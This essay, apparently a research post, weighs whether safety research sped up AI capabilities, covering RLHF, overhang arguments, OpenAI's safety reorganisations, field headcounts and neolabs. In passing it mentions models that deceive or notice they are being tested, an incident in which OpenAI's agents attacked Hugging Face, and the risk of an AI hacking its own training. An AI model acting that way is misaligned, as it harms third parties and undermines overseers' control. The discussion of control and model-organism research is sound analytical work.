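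Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. A commenter cites an interview in which Amodei said the company feared accelerating the race, though the commenter would like confirmation from someone with less at stake. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic gave up a large commercial opportunity for safety. This delayed the race only briefly, because OpenAI soon released ChatGPT.

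### Ngo's reading of the record

In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each developed a system like ChatGPT, and safety researchers were closely involved in all three. Ngo calls the outlook behind this "pragmatic alignment". By his account, people accepted almost any argument that building AI or working with AI companies would do good, and they rarely challenged anyone who misused such arguments. He concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He thinks nobody can reliably calculate whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, so he does not claim to know that it was. He objects that incentives distorted people's reasoning about it.

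The record clearly supports part of Ngo's argument. People with safety motives did much of the work that led to ChatGPT and its early rivals, and they justified it with safety arguments. But safety and capabilities research are easier to tell apart than Ngo suggests. Measuring how RLHF fails looks like safety research by almost any test, WebGPT looks mostly like capabilities research, and InstructGPT was a mixture. People could have sorted these projects fairly well if they had looked at effects as well as motives.

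It is much harder to say whether the researchers left safety worse off, partly because people disagree about the right comparison. One commenter thinks alignment would be in better shape at today's level of capability if every safety researcher had refused to do capabilities work. Another replies that this compares the researchers with an ideal version of themselves, and that alignment may well be ahead of where it would be if none of them had existed.

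### How much RLHF sped things up

Christiano still thinks the work on RLHF was worth doing. He argues that researchers need a basic solution before they can study its failures, and that more ambitious methods such as debate use the same components. He also thinks the work did little to speed up AI, because imitation worked nearly as well at first and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits.

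In a footnote he added much later, Christiano makes a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days, but the percentage is a guess and he is judging his own work.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted his defence, objected in the comments. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect was about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He added that no other capabilities-focused company had set up RLHF for itself except Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

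Habryka also remembered people defending their work on RLHF by saying it would probably not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies would have adopted it anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that the benefit was having it sooner. If so, he also made any capabilities gains from RLHF arrive sooner.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to other causes. It was a conversational assistant, it was easy to try, and people had not realised how good language models had become. They would have found out by GPT-4's release at the latest. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

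When Habryka and Christiano compared numbers, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the money to go directly towards AGI and more companies to join the race. These estimates are for the whole release, of which RLHF was only one part. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, and Christiano attributed much less. Both were writing in early 2023, before most of the investment boom.

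Two OpenAI models give indirect evidence of what RLHF added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, to imitate the answers reviewers had rated most highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons showing that the newer model was a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison leaves out part of what human feedback contributed.

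Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he considered it unviable as a product. He believed, based on an outside researcher's guesses, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor supervised training, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not.

Another suggestion in the same discussion, which fits both cases, is that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. Bad answers matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, so RLHF could have been commercially important even if it made little difference to the average answer. But the size of the speed-up depends on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF or an adequate substitute, and we can't tell that from this evidence.

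### A reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check. In a reply to Ngo, he says he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He thinks he should reconsider his career if those choices made things worse, but he is not convinced that they did.

Marks defends starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. Debate also uses human judgements, so if researchers had skipped the simple method and debate had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or the judgements alone were enough. He also expects nearly all progress in alignment to make AI more commercially useful, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. On this view, Ngo has to show that the work sped up AI and also weigh its benefits.

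Marks thinks those benefits could be considerable. Today's models could cause a lot of damage but mostly don't. They often write out their reasoning in language that people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, including much safety research.

Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected, but attributes most of them to luck. It is hard to credit safety research with everything on Marks's list. Even Marks thinks that much of it probably comes from building AI out of language models, and safety researchers can claim credit for that only if they also accept responsibility for the acceleration that came with it. Marks has an obvious stake in the answer, but he sides with Ngo on the arguments about overhang, which he finds "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

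### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential for progress that people could later use up suddenly. Christiano relied on the idea when he argued that avoiding RLHF would delay progress now and make it more abrupt later. The argument has four premises:

1. AI could already be more capable than it is, because people have not used all the available chips, money and techniques, or have not noticed what existing models can do.
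2. People will use this potential eventually, and the longer they wait, the more of it they will use at once.
3. Using some of it now leaves less for later, so AI will improve more slowly once it is close to being dangerous.
4. Time at that late stage is worth more than time now, because safety researchers will have realistic systems to study.

Suppose AI would become nearly dangerous in 60 months and dangerous 6 months after that. An early push on capabilities shortens the first period to 48 months and lengthens the second to 12. Dangerous AI then arrives after 60 months instead of 66, but researchers have twice as long to work with nearly dangerous systems. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more they can do in a late month than in an early one. Christiano thinks the great majority of effective safety work will happen late. For a similar reason, he would prefer the first training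 run for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society, to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers would then have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

Ngo objects that progress compounds. Earlier advances give people more to build on, and better AI systems help to build the next ones, as Christiano himself has argued. A commenter who defends the overhang argument replies that the argument is about how fast AI progresses from a given level of capability, whatever the date. If AI reaches that level sooner, the world will have fewer chips then, so the next step could take longer. This is a good reply, because compounding brings the dangerous period forward but does not necessarily shorten it.

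The investment that followed ChatGPT is a bigger problem for the argument, because it undermines the third premise. A successful product attracts money for more chips, data centres and researchers, which adds to the unused potential that the argument treats as a fixed stock to be used up. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. The argument's defender concedes that impressive demonstrations could weaken it by attracting hardware investment.

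Another defender thinks the race would have led to a boom whenever it began, and that a later boom would have been steeper. That may be true, but nobody has observed the later boom. One commenter who used to find this argument extremely convincing now doubts it, because they think four more years of chip improvements before language models took off would not have made progress much faster.

Several safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Ngo thinks that, in that case, there was little point in using up the spare hardware early. Defenders answer that even this kind of progress would be slower with fewer chips. They are probably right, but then it matters a great deal how many chips exist when it happens. Another commenter expects the software acceleration to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware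 investment, in which case the early push came at almost the worst possible time.

The argument also works only if some input stays scarce. Ngo complains that people have used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. If people speed up every input, nothing will be left to slow progress. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that better algorithms would help use up an overhang of chips. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of chips.

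Anyone who uses the overhang argument to justify a project should therefore say which input will stay scarce and why the project won't attract more of it. A team that privately shows a government what existing models can do might be able to do this, but a team that launches a popular product almost certainly can't.

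## How far agendas, teams and staff have converged

Ngo's history is mostly about safety researchers who worked inside AI companies. Safety organisations outside the companies have since become more like the companies too. Both groups now study many of the same topics and hire from the same small pool of people, and at least one new laboratory founded for safety raises money on the scale of a frontier developer. However, theoretical research is still done mostly outside the companies, and safety teams are still a small part of the companies' staff.

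### Shared research topics

Arb Research's survey lists the companies' safety teams as of 2025, along with people and groups working on each topic across the field. Arb reviewed a year of alignment papers and forum posts but spent only about two hours on each entry, so the survey is a better guide to who works on what than to how well they do it. The table below matches some of the companies' teams with an outside organisation working on the same topic.

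| Topic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Outside example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Preparedness | Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Alignment Evals, Frontier Red Team | METR |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability | Goodfire |
| Oversight | Safety Oversight | Amplified Oversight | Scalable Alignment | Aether, which studies the reasoning that models write out |
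| Control | Some work, no named team | Loss of Control | Control | Redwood Research |

Companies and outside groups also study deliberately misaligned models, often called model organisms. Researchers give a model a known fault and then test whether anyone can detect, explain or remove it. Anthropic researchers, for example, tested lie-detection techniques on a varied set of dishonest models. Truthful AI, a small research group, works on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow antisocial task also makes it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. OpenAI has published research on the features inside a model that control this effect.

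Some of these topics moved from outside organisations into the companies. Redwood Research introduced AI control, and Anthropic now has a team named after it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, dates the arrival of control, evaluations and model organisms to between 2021 and 2024. It finds that directions rarely die out completely, because usually other directions absorb them or they continue with less attention. Its yearly counts partly reflect how much material its compilers collected, so they show the order in which topics appeared more reliably than the size of each topic.

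The outside organisations have also moved closer to the companies, since much of their research is now on the behaviour of models the companies built. But the work still differs, even when the topic is the same. A large part of OpenAI's public safety research appears in its system cards, documents of about 60 pages that accompany its models, so a launch largely determines what the company reports and when. An outside evaluator can spend a year on a question that no launch depends on.

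The largest area in Arb Research's survey is iterative alignment, which consists mainly of adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs, as RLHF does. Outside organisations play only a small part in it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense", most of them in the companies' post-training teams, while only 5 to 50 work on control. The companies and outside organisations therefore overlap considerably in the topics they cover, but much less in how their people spend their time.

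### Theory and formal approaches

Theoretical safety research tries to establish what would make an AI system safe without relying mainly on experiments with current models. One branch, agent foundations, studies the goals and reasoning of idealised agents mathematically. Few of the companies' teams do comparable work, although Google DeepMind's working group on causal incentives takes a fairly similar approach.

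This branch is also very small outside the companies. A September 2025 headcount found the equivalent of 620 full-time staff at 68 active technical safety organisations. The three active groups it classified under agent foundations had eight people between them, and the Alignment Research Center, which does other theoretical work, had four. Together they make up about 2% of the total. The headcount also listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of agent foundations with about ten researchers, as having ended its technical work in 2024, and listed it again under advocacy.

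Conference papers show a similar imbalance. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It classified 2,328 as AI safety papers, of which 657 were about interpretability and 27 about agent foundations.

These figures probably understate the amount of theoretical work. Theorists often publish outside conferences, and Arb Research acknowledges that its survey mostly captures problems on which people can already write a paper. Even so, the figures are some evidence that part of the convergence came from the loss of theoretical research. When a theoretical institute stops doing research, the average outside organisation looks more like a company's safety team, even if nobody at the remaining organisations has changed topic.

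New groups still take up formal approaches. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that wants safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has moved its safety research closer to its other research. In 2023 it announced the Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

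OpenAI then disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to do technical alignment research. The Next Web's description of it as Superalignment's successor is therefore misleading, and Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment. The team's closure is weaker evidence about OpenAI's technical research than Superalignment's closure in 2024.

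A larger change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen said he wanted safety work to be part of developing frontier models and to influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product.

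Chen has a good argument for involving safety researchers early, because tests on a finished model can come too late, as Apollo Research argued after the Hugging Face attack. But safety and research don't need to share a manager for this to happen, since safety researchers could work on training projects every day and still report to someone who isn't responsible for research progress. If one executive is in charge of both, she could settle a disagreement between them herself, and the company's leaders might never hear about it.

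Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities, while it strengthened safeguards. This happened after the change, so the new structure does not prevent delays. But the delay also came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when the company was under intense outside scrutiny, and it doesn't show what the safety teams could have achieved by themselves.

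The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) and pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior people in different teams are responsible for different risks, and the dispute is over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. In practice, it matters who examines risks that cross those boundaries, such as an AI system that uses its hacking skills to interfere with its own training. Jain might do so, but she also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

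### Changes since October 2026

In early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* about what he considered the company's broken culture. Later that month, Aleksander Madry announced that he was returning to OpenAI. Madry had led its Preparedness team from its creation in 2023, moved to research on AI reasoning in mid-2024 and left in May 2026. He said he had then thought making AI more useful was most important, but that progress had since entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae reports that he will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on how the pace of progress should affect OpenAI's strategy.

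Madry's career shows how easily one person can move between safety and capabilities work within a company. His return brings risk assessment experience back to OpenAI, but it also gives another senior safety role to someone who works alongside the head of research, so it does not resolve the critics' concern about independence.

In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that the pilot programme is narrower than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the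 safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The programme brings outside evaluators closer to the company's daily work, but their position is still far from that of an employee.

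### Other developers

Anthropic has spread its safety research over more teams than its rivals. Arb Research counts thirteen, including one for stress-testing the company's own alignment work and another for the welfare of AI models. Google DeepMind keeps its threat models, evaluations and safety framework together in one team, which avoids some of the fragmentation that worries critics of OpenAI. Google DeepMind also has a public agenda for technical safety, while OpenAI had none in 2025. But having more teams or a public agenda doesn't determine who can stop a release, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be no stronger than OpenAI in that respect.

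Meta has gone further and describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, though it also has some separate alignment researchers. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* concludes that xAI and DeepSeek basically have no safety teams, though Arb Research lists two teams at xAI that work mostly on misuse. The overlap with independent safety organisations is therefore strongest at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and these three do not represent all developers.

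Even at those three companies, few employees work on safety. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at Anthropic, less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% at Meta and less than 1% at xAI. A safety nonprofit can closely resemble Anthropic's safety teams but have little in common with Anthropic as a whole.

### Counting people and money

The September 2025 headcount put technical safety staff at about 600 full-time equivalents and staff in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy, at about 500, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the size of each. This method misses safety researchers at universities and companies that do not present themselves as safety organisations. The count also includes some people who work on other things, and a researcher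 at one of the listed institutes thought that perhaps only a quarter of its staff should count.

The estimates for the companies are particularly doubtful. The headcount lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. If Anthropic had only 40, its thirteen safety teams would average about three members each.

In April 2026, someone who had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stop scaling up if tests reveal dangers they cannot handle, judged that Anthropic had most of the field's "skill-weighted" talent. The same author estimated that in 2024 Anthropic was the largest single employer but had less than half. The author did not measure this, and attributed the shift mainly to Anthropic's commercial success and the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI.

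A short calculation shows what the claim requires. Suppose each safety researcher at Anthropic counts as *w* average researchers elsewhere. Anthropic has the majority if

*w* × (researchers at Anthropic) > (researchers everywhere else)

According to the headcount, 580 researchers work elsewhere. If Anthropic has 40, *w* would have to exceed 14.5, which is hard to believe. If it has 200 (an illustrative figure), *w* would have to exceed 2.9, which is possible if the company has hired many of the most experienced people. The claim could therefore be right, but it depends on how many researchers Anthropic has, which nobody outside the company has established, and on a weighting that people would dispute.

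The same author concluded that the safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". One commenter called this an exaggeration because many other safety organisations exist. Another found it plausible for technical research but false for governance, forecasting and public opinion. The second objection seems fair, since nearly half the people in the headcount do non-technical work.

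The totals also understate how much experience matters. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so they are extremely selective in hiring. When a senior researcher leaves a nonprofit for a company, the nonprofit may also lose the ability to take on several beginners.

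MATS commissioned a fuller count of staff and spending in spring 2026. The contractor left the totals for MATS to publish, but explained in the notes why any total will be uncertain. Some funders hold leadership or advisory positions at several organisations, so a count can include the same person more than once, and it may miss contractors entirely. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps administer another funder's grants and also supports work on risks other than AI, so it is unclear how much of its budget to include. The count also describes the field just before a large inflow of money in 2026.

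A spending figure would be even less informative for the companies. Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, but this covers the whole organisation and leaves out most of the cost of developing Gemini. Dividing it between safety and capabilities would also raise all the classification problems discussed earlier.

### New laboratories and startups

The boundary between a safety organisation and a developer is least clear among new companies. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. It plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, in effect a promise of differential progress.

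Safe Superintelligence had previously raised $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 a source told Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, that Nvidia would invest another $5 billion. That would bring the total to $8 billion, or about $160 million for each of the laboratory's estimated 50 employees. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but called the investment substantial and said that access to its next generation of chips would increase the laboratory's computing power tenfold, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. The two companies will also collaborate on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms.

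Sutskever said his company has research worth scaling up. Nvidia decided to invest after seeing some of this closely guarded research, but safety researchers elsewhere can't check whether safety is ahead of capabilities because they have no published results. Until they do, the tenfold increase in computing power is better evidence that the company is doing capabilities research than its stated aim is that it is doing safety research.

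Conjecture, a startup founded in 2022, has tried almost the opposite approach. Its architecture, which it calls Cognitive Emulation, would limit what an AI system can do and make it reason in ways that people can follow and control. Building such a system is still capability work, because developers have to make it useful. But if the limits hold, the result would not be the most capable system possible. Conjecture had about ten people according to a 2025 headcount, which is tiny compared with the laboratories pursuing superintelligence.

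Goodfire, founded in 2024, works on interpretability and had about 29 people in the same count. As with other interpretability work, its contribution to safety depends largely on who uses its tools and for what, so that contribution could change with its customers even if its research stayed the same.

In an older case, the nonprofit Ought, which did alignment research aimed at scaling up good reasoning, spun off its research assistant Elicit as a public benefit corporation in September 2023. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there. Elicit later raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* asks how Ought's donors felt about paying for research that became a for-profit product.

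A friend of Elicit's founders replied that the donors were probably pleased. He estimated that Ought spent about $10 million over its lifetime and recovered about $8 million by selling its Elicit shares, money it can now spend on its mission. But the staff went to Elicit, and in a field short of experienced researchers, their departure may be a greater loss than the unrecovered money, unless Elicit's product does as much for safety as their research would have done.

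These companies are part of a wider boom in "neolabs", new laboratories that put long-term research ahead of immediate revenue. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab*, written by an investor, counts more than 40 that raised $40 billion over three years. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, and different definitions of a neolab probably account for the rest.

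Neither total measures investment in safety. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes neolabs that want to train models in new ways, automate scientific research or help people collaborate. Safety is not the stated purpose of most of them. The boom does show that investors will now pay for research without a product. A safety-focused group that wants to build AI can therefore raise sums that no nonprofit could, if investors believe its research will lead to more capable systems.

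### Possible causes of the convergence

Safety researchers may have converged because they saw the same evidence. Emergent misalignment was a surprising result that other groups could test for themselves, and many did. The author who worried about Anthropic also thinks that ambitious interpretability and several theoretical programmes have not produced major results, which would be a good reason to leave them. But university researchers can read the published evidence too, and they have not converged on everything that interests the companies and nonprofits. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at major conferences, only nine were about control. That count understates the work on control, because many control papers appear elsewhere, but the gap still suggests that evidence is only part of the explanation.

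People also carry topics with them when they change jobs. After Superalignment closed, Sutskever founded a laboratory and Leike went on to lead Scalable Alignment at Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, joined Thinking Machines Lab, a neolab. Arb Research lists Carlsmith among both the critics of AI companies and Anthropic's staff. Collaboration spreads topics too. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the conference safety papers but led only 42. If these staff links are the main cause of convergence, an organisation's topics should change soon after it hires from a company or starts working with a mentor there, even without new evidence.

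Shared funding could produce the same pattern, because one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, supports much of the field. If so, topics should change after the funder changes its priorities, and organisations with other income should change less.

Dependence on the companies' models explains particularly well why theorists' topics have converged least. As one researcher pointed out in reply to the April post, many of the most interesting or worrying behaviours don't occur in small models. Researchers who study them need a frontier model and tend to ask questions that their access allows. Theorists don't need that access. But the companies' commercial interests would also explain the difference, since a company has more use for a monitor it can deploy soon than for a theorem about idealised agents.

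OpenAI's embedded assessors offer a chance to separate some of these causes. Before the work begins, each of the four organisations could publish what it would study over the next year without the new access. Someone could then compare its actual projects with that plan, and with the projects of organisations that have the same funders and hire from the same places but have no assessors at OpenAI. If only the four shift towards OpenAI's topics, access is probably the cause. The comparison would be imperfect because these four may already have been the closest to OpenAI, so it would help to have their plans in writing first.

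## Arguments for doing capabilities research

A safety organisation can study a developer's models and hire its former staff while refusing to make AI more capable. People who think it should sometimes do capabilities research mainly argue that this research keeps safety work relevant, teaches skills, makes safety methods attractive to developers, brings influence, and does little harm because somebody else would soon have done it anyway.

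Experts disagree about how much these reasons justify. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked 22 well-informed people whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* contains the 11 answers it received, which also fed into a career review first published in June 2023. On a loose reading, four respondents opposed such work or were sceptical by default, four thought it was often worthwhile, and three said it depended heavily on the job. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew would disagree, so this tally doesn't measure how common each view was. The reasoning in the answers is more useful, though some of it concerns individual careers and doesn't apply to organisations.

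### Relevance

The relevance argument has three premises:

1. Some dangerous failures appear only in capable models trained with current methods.
2. To study these failures properly, researchers have to train such models themselves.
3. Researchers who can't train them will spend their time on failures that matter less.

If all three are true, a safety organisation should learn to build models near the frontier. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz recalls that even people who were very worried about AI accepted this as a reason for founding Anthropic.

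There is good evidence that some failures appear only in capable models. Labenz points out that GPT-2 doesn't show the deception and awareness of being tested that worry him most in newer models. His guest Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, adds that useful experiments on debate weren't possible until models were good enough at debating.

It is less clear that safety researchers have to train these models themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and examine its internals or train it further. Kidd thinks interpretability researchers hardly need frontier models, because today's open-weight models are roughly as capable as the previous generation of frontier models. This kind of research can also be fairly cheap. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a computing budget of $12,000 per fellow for a 12-week programme, far too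 little to train a frontier model.

Open-weight models are less adequate for research on supervision. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, researchers use a weaker model to teach a stronger one and test whether the stronger model can outperform its teacher. Kidd expects researchers to need more capable models to find out where such supervision fails, although he thinks they can still learn plenty from existing ones.

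An organisation that trains its own models needs nobody's permission to study them. Outsiders can sometimes work with a developer's models. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes a project for which Anthropic gave Greenblatt the access of an employee while he remained an outside researcher bound by confidentiality, an arrangement he thinks could be very good for safety research. But a developer can refuse or restrict such access, as OpenAI has done with its embedded assessors. An organisation can also get much of the same freedom by retraining an open-weight model, if that model is capable enough to show the failure being studied.

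Capabilities research may also use up time that safety researchers need. One of 80,000 Hours' respondents imagines a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that will survive for only 5 years after AGI arrives. Researchers must then solve half the problem before AGI arrives, which takes 10 years. If AGI is 10 years away, they finish just in time. If capabilities research brings it forward to 8 years, they will have solved only 40% of the problem by then. The other 60% will take 6 years, one year too long. No small organisation is likely to bring AGI forward by two years, but many of them together might have a noticeable effect.

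### Skill

People learn to train large models mainly by training them. Safety research increasingly requires the same engineering skill, which carries over from one project to another. On this argument, safety researchers should do some capabilities work for the experience, even if the results don't improve safety. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* notes that people who know how the newest models are built and run can do alignment work faster.

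One of 80,000 Hours' respondents thought that the benefit of what a junior employee learns at an AI developer probably outweighs the harm their work does, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities research. The first version of 80,000 Hours' career review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, ranked such jobs among the best ways to build a career in AI. Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events during the following year made the organisation more concerned about these companies, though it still thought some people should work for them.

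The main objection is that people can practise without advancing AI capabilities. An engineer can learn a lot by reproducing a published result, which gives developers nothing new. Many safety projects also teach the same skills, because removing dangerous knowledge from a model or deliberately training a misaligned one requires a working training system.

A defender could reply that developers keep their best methods secret, so people who reproduce published work learn old techniques. That is probably true of the largest training runs, but a nonprofit of thirty people couldn't afford to practise on those either. It would do better to hire someone who has already worked at a developer. The respondent who favoured junior jobs was most enthusiastic about researchers who spend time both inside and outside the companies, but warned that people get comfortable, keep getting promoted and never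 quite move on to safety work.

### Adoption

AI developers may leave out a safety method that makes their product worse, but they have a commercial reason to use one that improves it. Some people therefore argue that safety researchers should look for methods that make models safer and products better, even if this means advancing capabilities. For example, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* suggests process supervision, in which people or models assess the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

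Researchers call the performance or cost that a developer gives up for safety the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it using a model's score on general tests:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a safety method lowers a model's score from 80 to 76, the tax is 4 points. If the score rises to 83 instead, the tax is −3, and the developer gains capability as well as safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of using a method as part of the tax. This is sensible, because a developer might reject a method that doesn't lower the score but requires rebuilding the training system.

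Recent studies disagree about whether developers can avoid this tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models that had become less safe after being trained to reason at length before answering. Further training on safety examples restored their safety but significantly reduced their reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Of the two sets of safety examples tested, the more effective one also reduced accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

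*Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic text to the pre-training data to give the model better dispositions before post-training begins. This appeared to affect general capabilities only marginally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation and safety, finds that studies of the alignment tax measure several different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss.

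None of this amounts to a negative tax. InstructGPT, which labellers clearly preferred to GPT-3, is an older and more favourable example. But OpenAI trained it to follow instructions in general, so much of the gain may have had little to do with safety. To show that a safety method has a negative tax, researchers should compare two models whose post-training differs only in that method.

If a safety method really does make products better (a negative tax), developers have a strong incentive to find it themselves, which is a problem for the adoption argument. A safety organisation can probably contribute more where a method makes models less capable but the loss could be much smaller. Suppose a known method lowers a model's capability score by 10 points and the organisation finds a way to reduce the loss to 2. The model is still slightly less capable than it would be without the method, so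 the organisation has not advanced the frontier, but the developer has far less reason to leave the method out.

One of 80,000 Hours' respondents pointed out that even a pure gain in safety may be dangerous if it leads a developer to deploy a model it would otherwise have considered too risky. Kidd makes a similar point about RLHF by comparing AI to a plane whose passengers want a faster engine once they trust it to land where they want to go. The usual reply is that developers will deploy their models anyway, so the models might as well be safer. That reply is more convincing for safety work that addresses hidden deception, which customers may never notice, than for work that addresses unreliability, which can keep a product off the market.

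### Influence

According to the influence argument, a safety-focused organisation should build a capable model because governments and rival companies would then listen to it, and it would use their attention to improve norms and policy. Anthropic is the usual example. In Kidd's version, a developer could sell a model slightly less capable than the best one but clearly safer. This would prove that greater safety was feasible, and regulators and insurers could then penalise companies that failed to match that level of safety.

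Kidd presents this as the best safety argument for being near the frontier. He does not think it justifies the current race, which he calls "very reckless", and he thinks governments should be the ones to slow it. He also admits that almost nobody wants to use a model worse than the best available. The developer would therefore need customers who accept the alignment tax, or regulators who impose it on everyone, before it had the influence to persuade either group.

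Staying near the frontier also gets more expensive. Labenz recalls that Anthropic focused less on commercial products in its early days, and thinks it found it couldn't compete without showing investors it could bring in revenue. An organisation whose influence depends on having a capable model has to keep improving that model, so the argument sets no natural stopping point for capabilities research.

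80,000 Hours' respondents disagreed about whether people should take capabilities jobs to gain influence. One thought a job at a large developer was acceptable if the person could significantly improve trust between developers. As a rough threshold, the respondent suggested honestly lowering, by 1%, one developer's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. Nobody could measure this reliably, but the respondent also gave a more usable rule, that people who can't tell whether they are improving trust should probably stay out of capabilities research. Another thought that working on capabilities weakens the message conscientious people send by refusing to do it.

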